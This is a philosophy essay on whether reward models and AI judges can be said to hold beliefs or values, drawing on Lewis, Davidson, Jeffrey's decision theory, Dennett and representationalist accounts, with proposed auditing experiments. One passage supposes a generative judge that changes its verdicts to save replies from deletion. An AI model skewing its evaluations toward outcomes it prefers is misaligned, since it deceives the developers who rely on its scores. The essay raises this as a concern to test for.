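Reward models are in several respects better subjects for radical interpretation than Quine's villagers. Quine's linguist has to wait for a rabbit to appear, whereas an investigator can have a reward model score any reply to any prompt, as many times as they like. A developer can also consult the record of comparisons used in training, which is something like the life history that Lewis's principle of charity requires. Nobody has full physical knowledge of a person, but Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional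 Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system.

Some of Lewis's principles, however, barely apply to a scalar reward model. It doesn't produce sentences, so truthfulness and manifestation don't constrain its interpretation. The rationalization principle is about choosing among available actions, but a scalar model only scores responses and doesn't choose between them. More of the principles apply to a generative judge, because it writes sentences and chooses between responses.

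Lewis later changed the unit of interpretation from the individual to the kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, describes a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17. A defective 58C can enter that state without the usual effects. Lewis says that it still has the number in register 17, because the best interpretation of calculators of that kind assigns this meaning to the state. Likewise, on Lewis's view, Karl has the attitudes that the best scheme for his kind assigns to him, even if another scheme would fit him better in isolation.

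Whether a reward model's scores express values may depend on which kind the model belongs to. If the relevant kind is networks trained to predict raters' choices, the best scheme for the kind may treat every score as a prediction about raters. An unusually high score for "freedom" would then be a mistake about raters, much like the defective calculator's malfunction, and wouldn't express a value of the model's own. If the kind is narrower, say reward models built on Llama, and its members share the high score for "freedom", the score is no longer an exception, and a scheme that treats it as expressing a value is more likely to be the best one. Lewis concedes that the choice of kind can be unclear. He says that where equally good schemes assign conflicting attitudes, the attitudes are indeterminate to that extent.

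### Recovering belief and desire from preferences

An interpreter who knows which sentences Kurt holds true still knows little about what he wants. In a 1980 essay, "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", Davidson therefore starts from a different attitude, preferring one sentence true to another. An observer might discover that Kurt would rather have "Es regnet" true than "Es schneit" without knowing what either sentence means. Kurt's preference depends on what he takes the sentences to mean, how good he thinks the situations they describe would be, and what he thinks would probably be true in those situations. The interpreter therefore has to work out the meanings, values and probabilities together.

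This starting point seems to suit reward models, which rank sentences. Decision theorists also had ways of separating values from probabilities. Frank Ramsey used gambles, but an interpreter who doesn't understand Kurt's language can't tell which of his sentences describe a gamble. Davidson therefore turned to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, which doesn't use gambles. Jeffrey assigns each proposition a probability P and a desirability d. We can think of d as how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Davidson applies the same mathematics to sentences.

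Jeffrey's central axiom concerns two propositions s and t that have no chance of being true together. The desirability of "s or t" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

d(s or t) = (P(s)·d(s) + P(t)·d(t)) / (P(s) + P(t)).

Now let t be ¬s, the negation of s. Exactly one of the two must be true, so their probabilities add up to 1, and

d(s or ¬s) = P(s)·d(s) + (1 − P(s))·d(¬s).

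The sentence "s or ¬s" is a tautology, true whatever happens. Learning it is no news at all, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at zero. Solving for P(s) gives

P(s) = d(¬s) / (d(¬s) − d(s)).

Suppose s is "The ferry will run tomorrow" and that Ben's desirabilities are d(s) = 2 and d(¬s) = −1. Then P(s) = −1/(−1 − 2) = 1/3. The good news is twice as good as the bad news is bad, but they balance out when Ben knows only that one of them is true, so he must think the good news half as likely as the bad.

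To use this formula, the interpreter has to recognise negations and tautologies in a language they don't yet understand, and Davidson shows that they can identify these from preferences too. In Jeffrey's theory, s and ¬s can't both be better than a tautology or both be worse than one. Davidson rewrites this rule using only a connective that means "not both", which can be used to define "not", "and" and "or". He shows that if a subject isn't indifferent to everything, any connective that satisfies the rewritten rule in every case must mean "not both". The interpreter can then calculate probabilities and desirabilities for every sentence and see which events change them. If the probability Kurt gives "Es regnet" rises whenever it rains, that is evidence of what the sentence means.

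Even if Ben's preferences are perfectly coherent, more than one set of probabilities and desirabilities fits them. If we divide each desirability d by 1 + d/4 and multiply the matching probability by the same factor, the desirabilities 2 and −1 become about 1.33 and −1.33, and the probability that the ferry will run rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The new numbers obey Jeffrey's axiom and keep Ben's preferences in the same order, as long as he considers nothing as bad as −4. Davidson considers this indeterminacy harmless, like the choice between grams and ounces. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson disagree in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They argue that someone may definitely be more confident of one proposition than another, while Jeffrey's method can leave open which it is. Stronger axioms could settle the matter, but ordinary people don't satisfy them, and other versions of decision theory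 use information that a radical interpreter couldn't have.

A reward model's scores give the sizes of the gaps between responses as well as their order, but those gaps are predictions about raters' choices. Nothing in the training makes them measure desirability in Jeffrey's sense, so they don't by themselves solve this problem.

### When the formula fails

Suppose that a sentence and its negation both rank above the tautology, with d(s) = 2 and d(¬s) = 1. The formula gives P(s) = 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which can't be a probability. This happens because the tautology's desirability, 0, has to be a weighted average of the other two, and no weighted average of 2 and 1 is 0. If both rank below the tautology, with d(s) = −1 and d(¬s) = −2, the formula gives P(s) = 2, which can't be a probability either.

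A reward model could easily produce such scores. When scoring replies to the question of whether the ferry will run tomorrow, it might give 2 to "Yes, it will", 1 to "No, it won't" and 0 to "Either it will or it won't", because the last reply is useless. On a heated moral question, it might score "Either it's wrong or it isn't" above both definite answers, because that reply avoids taking sides.

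The free constant and the arbitrary scale of the scores can't explain this failure. If we don't set the tautology's desirability at zero, the formula becomes

P(s) = (d(s or ¬s) − d(¬s)) / (d(s) − d(¬s)).

Both definite answers still score above the tautology if we add 5 to all three scores, double them, or stretch the gaps between them unevenly without changing their order. This test therefore avoids the scale problem that affects Elle's opinion shares.

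Most people would rank the three replies in the same order if asked which was best, and their beliefs about the ferry could be coherent, so the ranking doesn't show that the reward model is irrational. Quine advises suspecting the translation first, and the likely error here is to read a high score for s as a preference that s be true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a similar puzzle about people, asking how Davidson's interpreter, who sees someone choose a sentence, can tell whether that person believes it or wants it to be true. A reward model may also score a reply highly because it is helpful, polite or on topic.

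Jeffrey's theory fits the scores better if the propositions are about what the assistant says. Suppose the policy answers "yes" 50 percent of the time, "no" 30 percent of the time and with the tautology 20 percent of the time. If the scores are again 2, 1 and 0, the average score is 1.3. The negation of "The assistant answers yes" is now "The assistant gives one of the other replies", which has an average score of 0.6. The proposition that the assistant gives one of the three replies is certain, so it serves as the tautology in Jeffrey's theory, and its score of 1.3 lies between 0.6 and 2, as the theory requires. The formula gives (1.3 − 0.6)/(2 − 0.6) = 1/2, which is the probability that the assistant answers "yes". GRPO likewise makes the typical reply the zero point by subtracting the group average.

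The probability of 1/2 is the policy's rate of saying "yes", which we had to supply. The reward model contributes only the desirabilities, and the calculation yields no belief about the ferry.

Judging by its scores alone, then, the attitudes we can most plausibly attribute to a reward model are preferences about what assistants say. A model might prefer that assistants name freedom as the greatest thing. Saying that it values freedom requires a further inference, from the reply to its subject. This inference is often safe with people, because most of those who like to hear freedom praised also like freedom, and we can check by watching what they do when freedom is at stake. We can't make this check with a scalar reward model that scores only conversation. A model that scored an agent's actions, such as deleting files or sending money, would provide better evidence, because those actions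 change the world instead of only describing it.

### Thin evidence and the need for speech

Critics can object that a score is too little behaviour to support any interpretation. Davidson's essay on Turing's test, which asks whether a computer can pass for a person in a written conversation, lends this objection some support. He argues that an interpreter can learn from the conversation whether the machine has mastered the syntax of a language, but not whether its words mean anything. To find that out, the interpreter has to see what in the shared world causes the responses. A reward model receives only text, so nobody can observe it responding to rain when it scores "It is raining".

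An interpretationist can answer that the evidence about a reward model includes more than its scores. Lewis's interpreter may use everything about the system, including its inner workings and its training history, which involved writers and raters who did see the rain. An investigator can also describe the weather in the prompt and check whether the scores follow the description. Davidson would probably not accept this, since the model would be responding to words about rain rather than to rain. His objection has less force against attributions that concern replies. If an auditor says that a reward model prefers deferential answers, the relevant part of the world is the answers themselves, which both the auditor and the model can access.

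Davidson also holds that a creature can have thoughts only if it has the concept of being wrong by its own standards, and that only creatures that communicate with others can have this concept. This requirement is harder to meet, because it means that a believer must be able to interpret speech as well as be interpretable. A scalar reward model doesn't take part in conversation. A generative judge writes down its reasons, but writing "I was mistaken" doesn't show that it understands what a mistake is.

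Lewis doesn't impose this requirement. In the method he prefers, the interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and evidence, with no special attention to his language, and then works out what his words mean. On this approach, a system that couldn't speak could still have attitudes. So someone who attributes values to a scalar reward model can use Davidson's method of interpretation, but has to agree with Lewis about what it takes to have a mind.

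### Whose values does charity find?

The most important practical objection is that charity may lead auditors to read their own values into the model. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same person in three different ways. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity relies on our own opinion of what the subject ought to believe, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His reply is reasonable as philosophy, but an auditor is looking for values that the developers didn't intend, and crude charity tends to explain those away.

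Davidson argues that we can identify an error only against a background of agreement. The more someone gets right about a subject, the more clearly we can see their mistakes. He makes the same point about values, arguing that two people can disagree about the worth of something only if they share enough beliefs and values to be talking about the same thing.

In the single-word experiments, for example, the low scores for "Jews" under both questions stand out only because words with negative meanings generally scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing, as an English speaker would expect.

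The background agreement doesn't have to include the point in dispute. An auditor has to assume that the model treats "torture" as a word for something bad, but not that it shares the auditor's view of the minimum wage. If the auditor uses uncontroversial examples to settle what words mean before looking at scores on controversial ones, there is less room to adjust the meanings until the model agrees with the auditor.

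This doesn't remove the danger entirely, because people who agree about what the words mean can still describe the same scores differently. Ghate and colleagues found that scorers tended to choose replies that gave God little importance. A secular auditor might call this preference neutral, and a devout one might call it hostile to religion. Lewis suggests that when equally good interpretations conflict, we may attribute only what they agree on. Both auditors could accept that the scorers favour such replies, but they would have to avoid calling the preference neutral or hostile until further evidence supported one description.

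## The intentional stance

The secular and the devout auditor agree about which replies score higher, so more scores of the same kind would not settle their dispute. They could instead test whose description better predicts scores neither has seen. If the scorers are hostile to religion, for example, they should also mark down a prayer that a user requested. Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind around this kind of test. Davidson and Lewis also tied attitudes to the best interpretation, but Dennett judges an interpretation by how well it predicts.

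### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would calculate the move using the state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature, which is possible only in principle. From the design stance, the player assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and follows the steps of its program. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose the best move it can find.

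In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turns this into a general procedure. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett claims that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour this procedure reliably predicts.

When a system does something irrational, we can add an exception and keep using the intentional stance. If we need many exceptions, the predictions become cumbersome, and Dennett says we end up dropping the assumption of rationality and returning to the design stance. Someone who attributes values to a reward model soon needs such exceptions, for instance that it also favours common words.

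A design-stance description of a reward model might be "Developers fitted it to these comparisons, starting from this base model." An intentional description might be "It values communion", psychologists' term for closeness to and care for other people. The question is whether the second description adds anything to the first.

### Lecterns and thermostats

Prediction can look like too easy a test for beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would correctly predict from this that it will not move. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

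A thermostat is a harder case. We can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, and Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs. But the same mechanism, with a different sensor and switch, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are about room temperature only because of what it is connected to. As engineers add features such as a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the device could do fewer other jobs and its states become more definitely about heat. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which such a device becomes a real believer.

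By this measure, a scalar reward model is lopsided, because it responds to text on any subject but outputs a single number. If developers changed one sign in a chatbot's training procedure, the same reward model would push the chatbot away from "love" instead of towards it. The comparisons used to train the reward model give some reason to read a high score as approval, whatever developers do with it later. Still, calling the score a preference partly describes how people built the network and connected it to the chatbot's training.

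### When a pattern is real

Dennett's critics asked whether beliefs are real on his view or only a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers with a picture of 900 black or white dots, in which black bars alternate with white ones. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions can be much shorter. If each dot has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. At 25 percent it takes about 730, and at 50 percent it takes 900, so the description saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the data themselves, whether or not anyone has found that description.

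A description can contain errors and still capture a real pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in those errors and uses a more complicated rule that is right more often. If both make money, both patterns are real. Dennett applies this to people as well. Two interpreters could predict the same woman's behavior equally well over the years and still disagree about crucial cases, and no deeper fact would show which of them had described her real beliefs.

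Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purpose. For example, "longer replies score higher" may also shorten a list of a reward model's scores, but it doesn't describe an opinion or a value. Dennett needs patterns that we can describe only by treating the system as an agent. His example is a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Countless different finger movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market, and their common feature is that each is a way of placing the order.

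Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes this a strict requirement, the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only if they unite episodes that no simpler explanation unites. Suppose a sea creature moves its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule covers everything it does, so there is no reason to add that it wants food. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different signs, meets the condition because its movements have only their tendency to bring it food in common. Thermostats fail the unity condition, and so would a reward model that simply gave high scores to affectionate words.

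### Defences for language models

Several philosophers now apply these ideas to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that language models only pass on human writing, as libraries do. They asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and then state true facts about that person. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction, and they take this to be Robespierre. The training text presumably never calls him that, so the model could not have copied the connection between the name and Robespierre. If we suppose the model intends the name to mean Robespierre, we can explain what it wrote and predict its answers to further questions.

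By their standard, a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and sufficiently accurate across a wide enough range of possible circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to is about as simple as saying that it falls because of gravity, but predicts much less. As they present it, interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular inner workings, and it allows simple systems to have attitudes. They mention rabbits and spiders, and cite the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate but not very useful to describe thermostats this way. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

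A scalar reward model produces no text, so it cannot provide evidence like Marion Starlight, but an auditor can still apply the same standard to its scores.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way to make plans. One such agent, in a simulated village, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, and all those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. The paper also borrows a distinction from the philosopher William Child. Pure interpretationism holds that a system has certain beliefs if we can interpret it as having them. Supplemented interpretationism also requires some further condition. Some pure versions might give beliefs to thermometers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Dennett as avoiding this by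 requiring that beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people readily describe chatbots as wanting and believing things. It treats this as evidence that chatbots do have desires and beliefs, though other evidence can defeat it. The argument covers only undemanding states such as these, and the paper urges more caution about consciousness. It does not apply as easily to reward models, because the public never interacts with them. Researchers do describe reward models this way, and Grzankowski and colleagues would take them literally unless another reading is more plausible. An obvious alternative reading of "this reward model values love" is that the model reliably scores love above other things.

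### Testing "it values communion"

To compare the two descriptions, an auditor could collect pairs of replies to the same prompts, so that the free constant in the scores cancels. People who haven't seen the scores would rate how much each reply favours closeness between people. The auditor would set aside some pairs, including whole topics such as emigration and boarding schools, and use the rest to fit two formulas for the gap between the scores:

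value description: gap = k · Δcommunion

design description: gap = b₁ · Δlength + b₂ · Δfrequency + b₃ · Δtraining + b₄ · Δbase.

Each Δ is a difference between the two replies. Δcommunion compares their ratings for closeness, Δfrequency compares how common their words are, Δtraining compares how often raters chose similar replies in the training comparisons, and Δbase compares their probabilities under the base model. A third formula would include all five terms. The auditor would then test how well each formula predicts the pairs set aside.

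Dennett's criterion lets us weigh accuracy against brevity. Suppose there are 1,000 of these pairs, and we record only which reply in each scored higher. The raw list takes 1,000 bits. If the value description predicts 80 percent of the pairs correctly, correcting its errors takes about 722 bits. If the design description predicts 85 percent correctly, correcting its errors takes about 610. We also have to count the bits needed to state each description. If the design description takes over 112 bits more to state, the value description is shorter overall, although it makes more mistakes. An auditor who cares about the size of the gaps can apply the same method to the errors in the predicted gaps.

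This count is easy to rig because a short phrase can stand for a lot of information. "Communion" is a short word because readers already know roughly what it covers, and "these comparisons" is a short phrase because it points to a dataset that may have 850,000 entries. Dennett warns of a similar trick with names. Calling a picture "F" looks like an efficient description, but a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names as long as the pictures. The auditor should either count background knowledge for both descriptions or leave it out for both.

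The design description is better if the communion ratings add nothing to its predictions and using them alone saves little or nothing. The value description gains support if it predicts almost as well with its one coefficient, or if adding it clearly improves the predictions, especially on the topics set aside. If it helps only with questions about family, the auditor should attribute only a preference about family advice. If neither formula predicts much, the auditor has no grounds for attributing the value, and the design description needs better variables.

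The two descriptions need 722 and 610 bits, far fewer than the raw list, as long as neither description takes long to state. Both patterns are then real by Dennett's criterion, and a pure interpretationist might accept that as enough to attribute the value. Someone who accepts the supplemented version would also require the value to explain the scores better than the design description does. They could therefore agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether the reward model values communion.

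Even if the value formula succeeds, the reward model may just be scoring affectionate wording highly. A better experiment keeps the replies fixed and changes a fact in the prompt. Suppose Ana asks whether to take a job in Leeds or one in Bristol, and mentions that her sister lives in Leeds. The auditor scores "Take the job in Leeds" and "Take the job in Bristol", then moves the sister to Bristol and scores both replies again. Their length, word frequency and warmth have not changed. If the reward model values closeness and takes the prompt to be true, the Bristol reply's score should rise relative to the Leeds reply's. This prediction combines a belief with a desire, which distinguishes the intentional stance from an ordinary regression.

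Dennett makes a similar point about a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If an experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a law about bodily movements predicts that the mouse will take four steps and jab at the air, whereas anyone who thinks the mouse wants food expects it to take a fifth step.

### Does the training history compete?

If the gap does change when the sister moves, the training data could still explain the change, perhaps because raters often preferred advice to live near relatives. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such an explanation gives us reason to reject a mental one only if the two compete and the training explanation is better. Often they don't compete. A happy childhood may explain why someone values family without casting doubt on whether they do. In the same way, the training comparisons might explain how a reward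 model came to value communion.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) accepts that a description of a system's calculations and a psychological description can both be true. But a chatbot's training on human text already leads us to expect it to report feelings, so such reports are weak evidence that it has them. For the same reason, if raters liked replies about love, a reward model's high scores for "love" are weak evidence that it values love.

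The useful cases are those where the two descriptions predict different scores. For example, raters may have rejected affectionate replies to programming questions. If the scores follow the raters' habits topic by topic, the design description accounts for them. If a preference for closeness carries over to topics that the comparisons never covered, the value description predicts scores that the comparisons alone do not. The base model might be the source of that preference, as the experiments by Christian and colleagues suggest. However, knowing that a reward model started from Gemma doesn't help predict its scores for replies about boarding schools until someone has found out what starting from Gemma does. Grzankowski and colleagues make the same complaint about explaining language models as "matrix multiplication", which fits any output equally well.

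None of the three 2025 studies of reward models included this comparison. Their results show patterns in the scores, but not that attributing a value to the model predicts those patterns better than knowing how it was trained.

Dennett uses "opinion" for something more sophisticated than an ordinary belief, roughly a bet that a particular sentence is true. A reward model's score for "The state should raise the minimum wage" is instead a prediction that raters will choose that sentence. To attribute an opinion in Dennett's sense to the model, an auditor would need evidence that its scores depend on what it treats as true as well as on what raters like.

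### Objections

In 1981, Ned Block described an imaginary machine that looks up each reply in a stored list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine would behave like an intelligent person. Similarly, a table of scores for every prompt and reply would pass every test of a reward model's values. The unity condition does not exclude the table, since no single simple rule covers its entries. A pure interpretationist has to accept that the table has values, but a supplemented interpretationist can avoid this by adding a condition about how a system produces its behaviour.

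Actual reward models are not such tables, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 10^102 possible replies of just 20 tokens, far more than any network could store. So Block's machine is a serious problem for interpretationism as a theory of what attitudes are, but it gives little reason to distrust a well-tested attribution of opinions or values to a real network.

Another objection is that a description's usefulness is a fact about us. Anyone who has a reward model can run it and read off the score, whereas the chess player had no better method than the intentional stance. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, but they would miss real patterns, such as what all the ways of ordering 500 shares have in common. Running a reward model likewise gives its scores one at a time,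 without showing what they have in common. Dennett says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. Bennett thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance" because it makes attribution sound more optional than it is.

The objection that a reward model pursues nothing is harder to answer. Dennett's procedure ends by predicting what the system will do to get what it wants. A scalar reward model gives "love" a high score, but not as a means to anything, and it would give the same score if nobody used the score. A defender could attribute the goal to the whole training system, which changes the chatbot until high-scoring answers become common. The value would then belong to the system that developers set up, not to the reward model alone. A defender could instead say that ranking replies is enough for a preference, but many theories of desire deny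 this.

### Moral status

Dennett's 1971 account separates the intentional stance from questions of consciousness and moral standing. Someone can treat a chess computer as an agent while playing against it and as a machine while repairing it, without inconsistency or cruelty. On this view, finding that a reward model values communion gives developers no reason to hesitate before deleting it. Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationism does not imply consciousness either, and Grzankowski and colleagues hold that attributing consciousness or moral agency requires much stronger evidence than attributing belief or desire.

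Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how attitudes could matter morally. They hold that anything with wellbeing has moral status, so we must consider what is good or bad for it. On one family of theories, an individual's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. To extend the argument to a reward model, we would have to accept that it has real desires, that satisfying desires is enough for wellbeing, and that an unconscious thing can have wellbeing. They chose language agents as the strongest case, and a scalar reward model lacks the plans and memories that those agents have.

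The result would also be strange, because training a chatbot to give high-scoring answers would benefit a reward model whose preferences are about what assistants say. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject at least one of the three assumptions.

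## The view that attitudes need inner states and action

The easiest of these three assumptions to doubt is that a reward model has real desires. Representationalists think of a desire as a state inside the system, not a pattern in its output. In the version that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes that a bridge is safe only if it has an internal state that represents the bridge as safe and has the right effects on the rest of the system. To want the bridge to be safe, the system needs a state with the same content but different effects, ones that move it towards making the bridge safe. If representationalists are right, no pattern of scores, however consistent, is enough for a reward model to hold an opinion or a value.

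### Why scores might not be enough

A dog show judge might give marks that closely follow the breed standards, yet keep mongrels with crooked backs at home. "She prizes straight backs" predicts her marks very well, but she would give the same marks whether she loved straight backs, found them ugly or didn't care. We learn what she likes from the dogs she chooses to live with. A scalar reward model only gives scores, so it has no equivalent of that choice.

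An interpretationist can reply that if a reward model does nothing except score, it has no hidden preference that its scores could fail to reveal. But if we knew only a show judge's marks, we would have no more reason to say that she likes straight backs than that she applies a rule about them. An interpretationist who treats the reward model the same way should say it is indeterminate whether the model likes what it scores highly or applies a rule about it.

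### Four conditions on a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that we should look for a language model's beliefs in its internal states. We can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting them choose which of the two will win them a dollar. A language model can't collect the dollar, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein want to know whether the model internally tags sentences as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true using only the model's internal state as the model processes that sentence.

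They set four conditions, which a tag can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right about things the model should know, such as settled facts. Coherence requires it to give paraphrases the same verdict, to treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, and to cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Uniformity requires one way of reading the tag to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the tag. If researchers flip the tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should stop recommending an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain.

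A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found a model's representation of truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80 percent accurate on statements such as "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing. Coherence alone isn't enough either, since a representation of "most Westerners believe this" would be roughly as coherent as a representation of truth.

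Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behaviour changed reliably when their internal states were steered along the directions that the probes had found. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. However, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which truth probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) mentions an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a claim was true. That shift doesn't rule out belief, since people also change their minds in conversation, but measuring the representation once may not reveal much about what the model will treat as true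 later.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

None of these tests used a reward model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the insides of reward models, calls such work "almost non-existent". But a reward model starts with most of its base model's network, including any tag for truth, and indirect evidence suggests that a tag could survive further training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can damage a language model's ability to say "I don't know", but that probes fitted to the base model still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. Training a reward model changes the network for a different purpose, so this finding is a reason to expect the tag in a reward model but doesn't show that it is there.

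The obvious difference is in the output. Nadaf writes the score as

r = w · h + b.

Here h is the network's final internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers in one of the models Nadaf studied. The head multiplies each number in h by a matching weight in the list w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. Suppose h had only two numbers, one that rises when a reply praises freedom and one that rises when a reply is true. If their weights were 0.5 and 0, h would contain information about truth, but that information wouldn't affect the score. So a reward model can represent a lot of information that doesn't affect its scores.

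The use condition may be easier to test in a reward model than in a chatbot. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so it is hard to say how a chatbot should behave after researchers alter one of its beliefs. But if a reward model's raters mostly preferred correct answers, changing its internal label for a correct answer from true to false should lower that answer's score. Nadaf's library can already add a direction to the internal state and measure how the score changes. It includes directions for features such as confidence, formality and helpfulness, but not for truth, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

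Whether the model's internal states are coherent is also untested, and can't be determined from its scores. Even if a reward model's scores for replies about the ferry break Jeffrey's rules, its internal tag for whether the ferry will run could still be coherent. A representationalist could therefore attribute a belief to the model even when its scores are too incoherent for Davidson's method to identify one.

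These conditions were designed for beliefs, and they fit values less well. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for values, because there is no set of correct answers about what a network should value. Chalmers notes that training a probe requires known right answers, and that it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals. The other conditions can be adapted. If a reward model values freedom, we would expect a single internal direction to respond to freedom in replies about both emigration and boarding schools, and to raise the score in both cases.

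Researchers have begun to find candidates for these inner states with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in a reward model and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the model's preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose scores can be traced to a small number of features. But a feature that responds to safety does not by itself amount to a preference for safety, since it might respond both to a recipe for poison and to a refusal to give one.

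Nadaf's main result gives reason for caution about inferring values from such components. The formula gives the exact amount each component of the network adds to the score. Nadaf compared these amounts with the effect of swapping each component's activity between a better and a worse reply and running the network again. Across about 695 pairs of replies, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A component that seems to add a lot to the score for "freedom" may therefore make little difference when changed. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network compensate.

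### Whether scoring is an act

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines whether language models have both inner representations and robust dispositions to act. It finds strong evidence for the representations. For example, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could then read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers edited that activity to change the colour of a piece, the model's next moves suited the edited board, so it was using the representation.

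Goldstein and Levinstein consider the question about action open. Coding agents divide a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails, which looks like pursuing a goal. But users supply the goals, each session usually starts without memory of the last, and a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply they offer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that the varied behaviour all serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

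A scalar reward model might well have the same representations, but it does much less that could count as action. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. When a reward model gives "freedom" a high score, we have no reason to think the network represents anything that the score brings about.

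Scoring may itself be an act, as it is for the judge at the dog show, but the judge can consider the consequences of her marks. If she heard that the winner would go to a cruel owner, she might mark her favourite down. An investigator could test whether a scalar reward model does the same by adding to the prompt that the developer will delete every high-scoring reply. Nothing in ordinary training connects the model's scores to what happens afterwards, so it would probably rank the replies in the same order.

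A generative judge is a better candidate because it writes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system can act through text alone, since a person who could only send messages could still have beliefs and desires. If a judge reliably changed its verdict to save a reply from deletion, even under different wordings, it would come much closer to acting on a preference, and its developer would have reason to worry.

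### One system that values and acts

The reward model and the policy might instead be parts of one system, in which the reward model does the valuing and the policy does the acting. But they ordinarily work together only during training, when the reward model's scores help to change the policy's weights. After that, the chatbot answers users without computing any scores. The policy may have acquired dispositions from the reward model, but that does not make them one system, just as a pupil who acquires habits from a teacher remains a separate person.

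In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that favour freedom, the combined system will keep selecting such replies, and a change in the scores will immediately change its output. Someone who requires both inner states and action has more reason to attribute a preference to this system than to the policy or the reward model alone, although the preference may be about replies rather than freedom.

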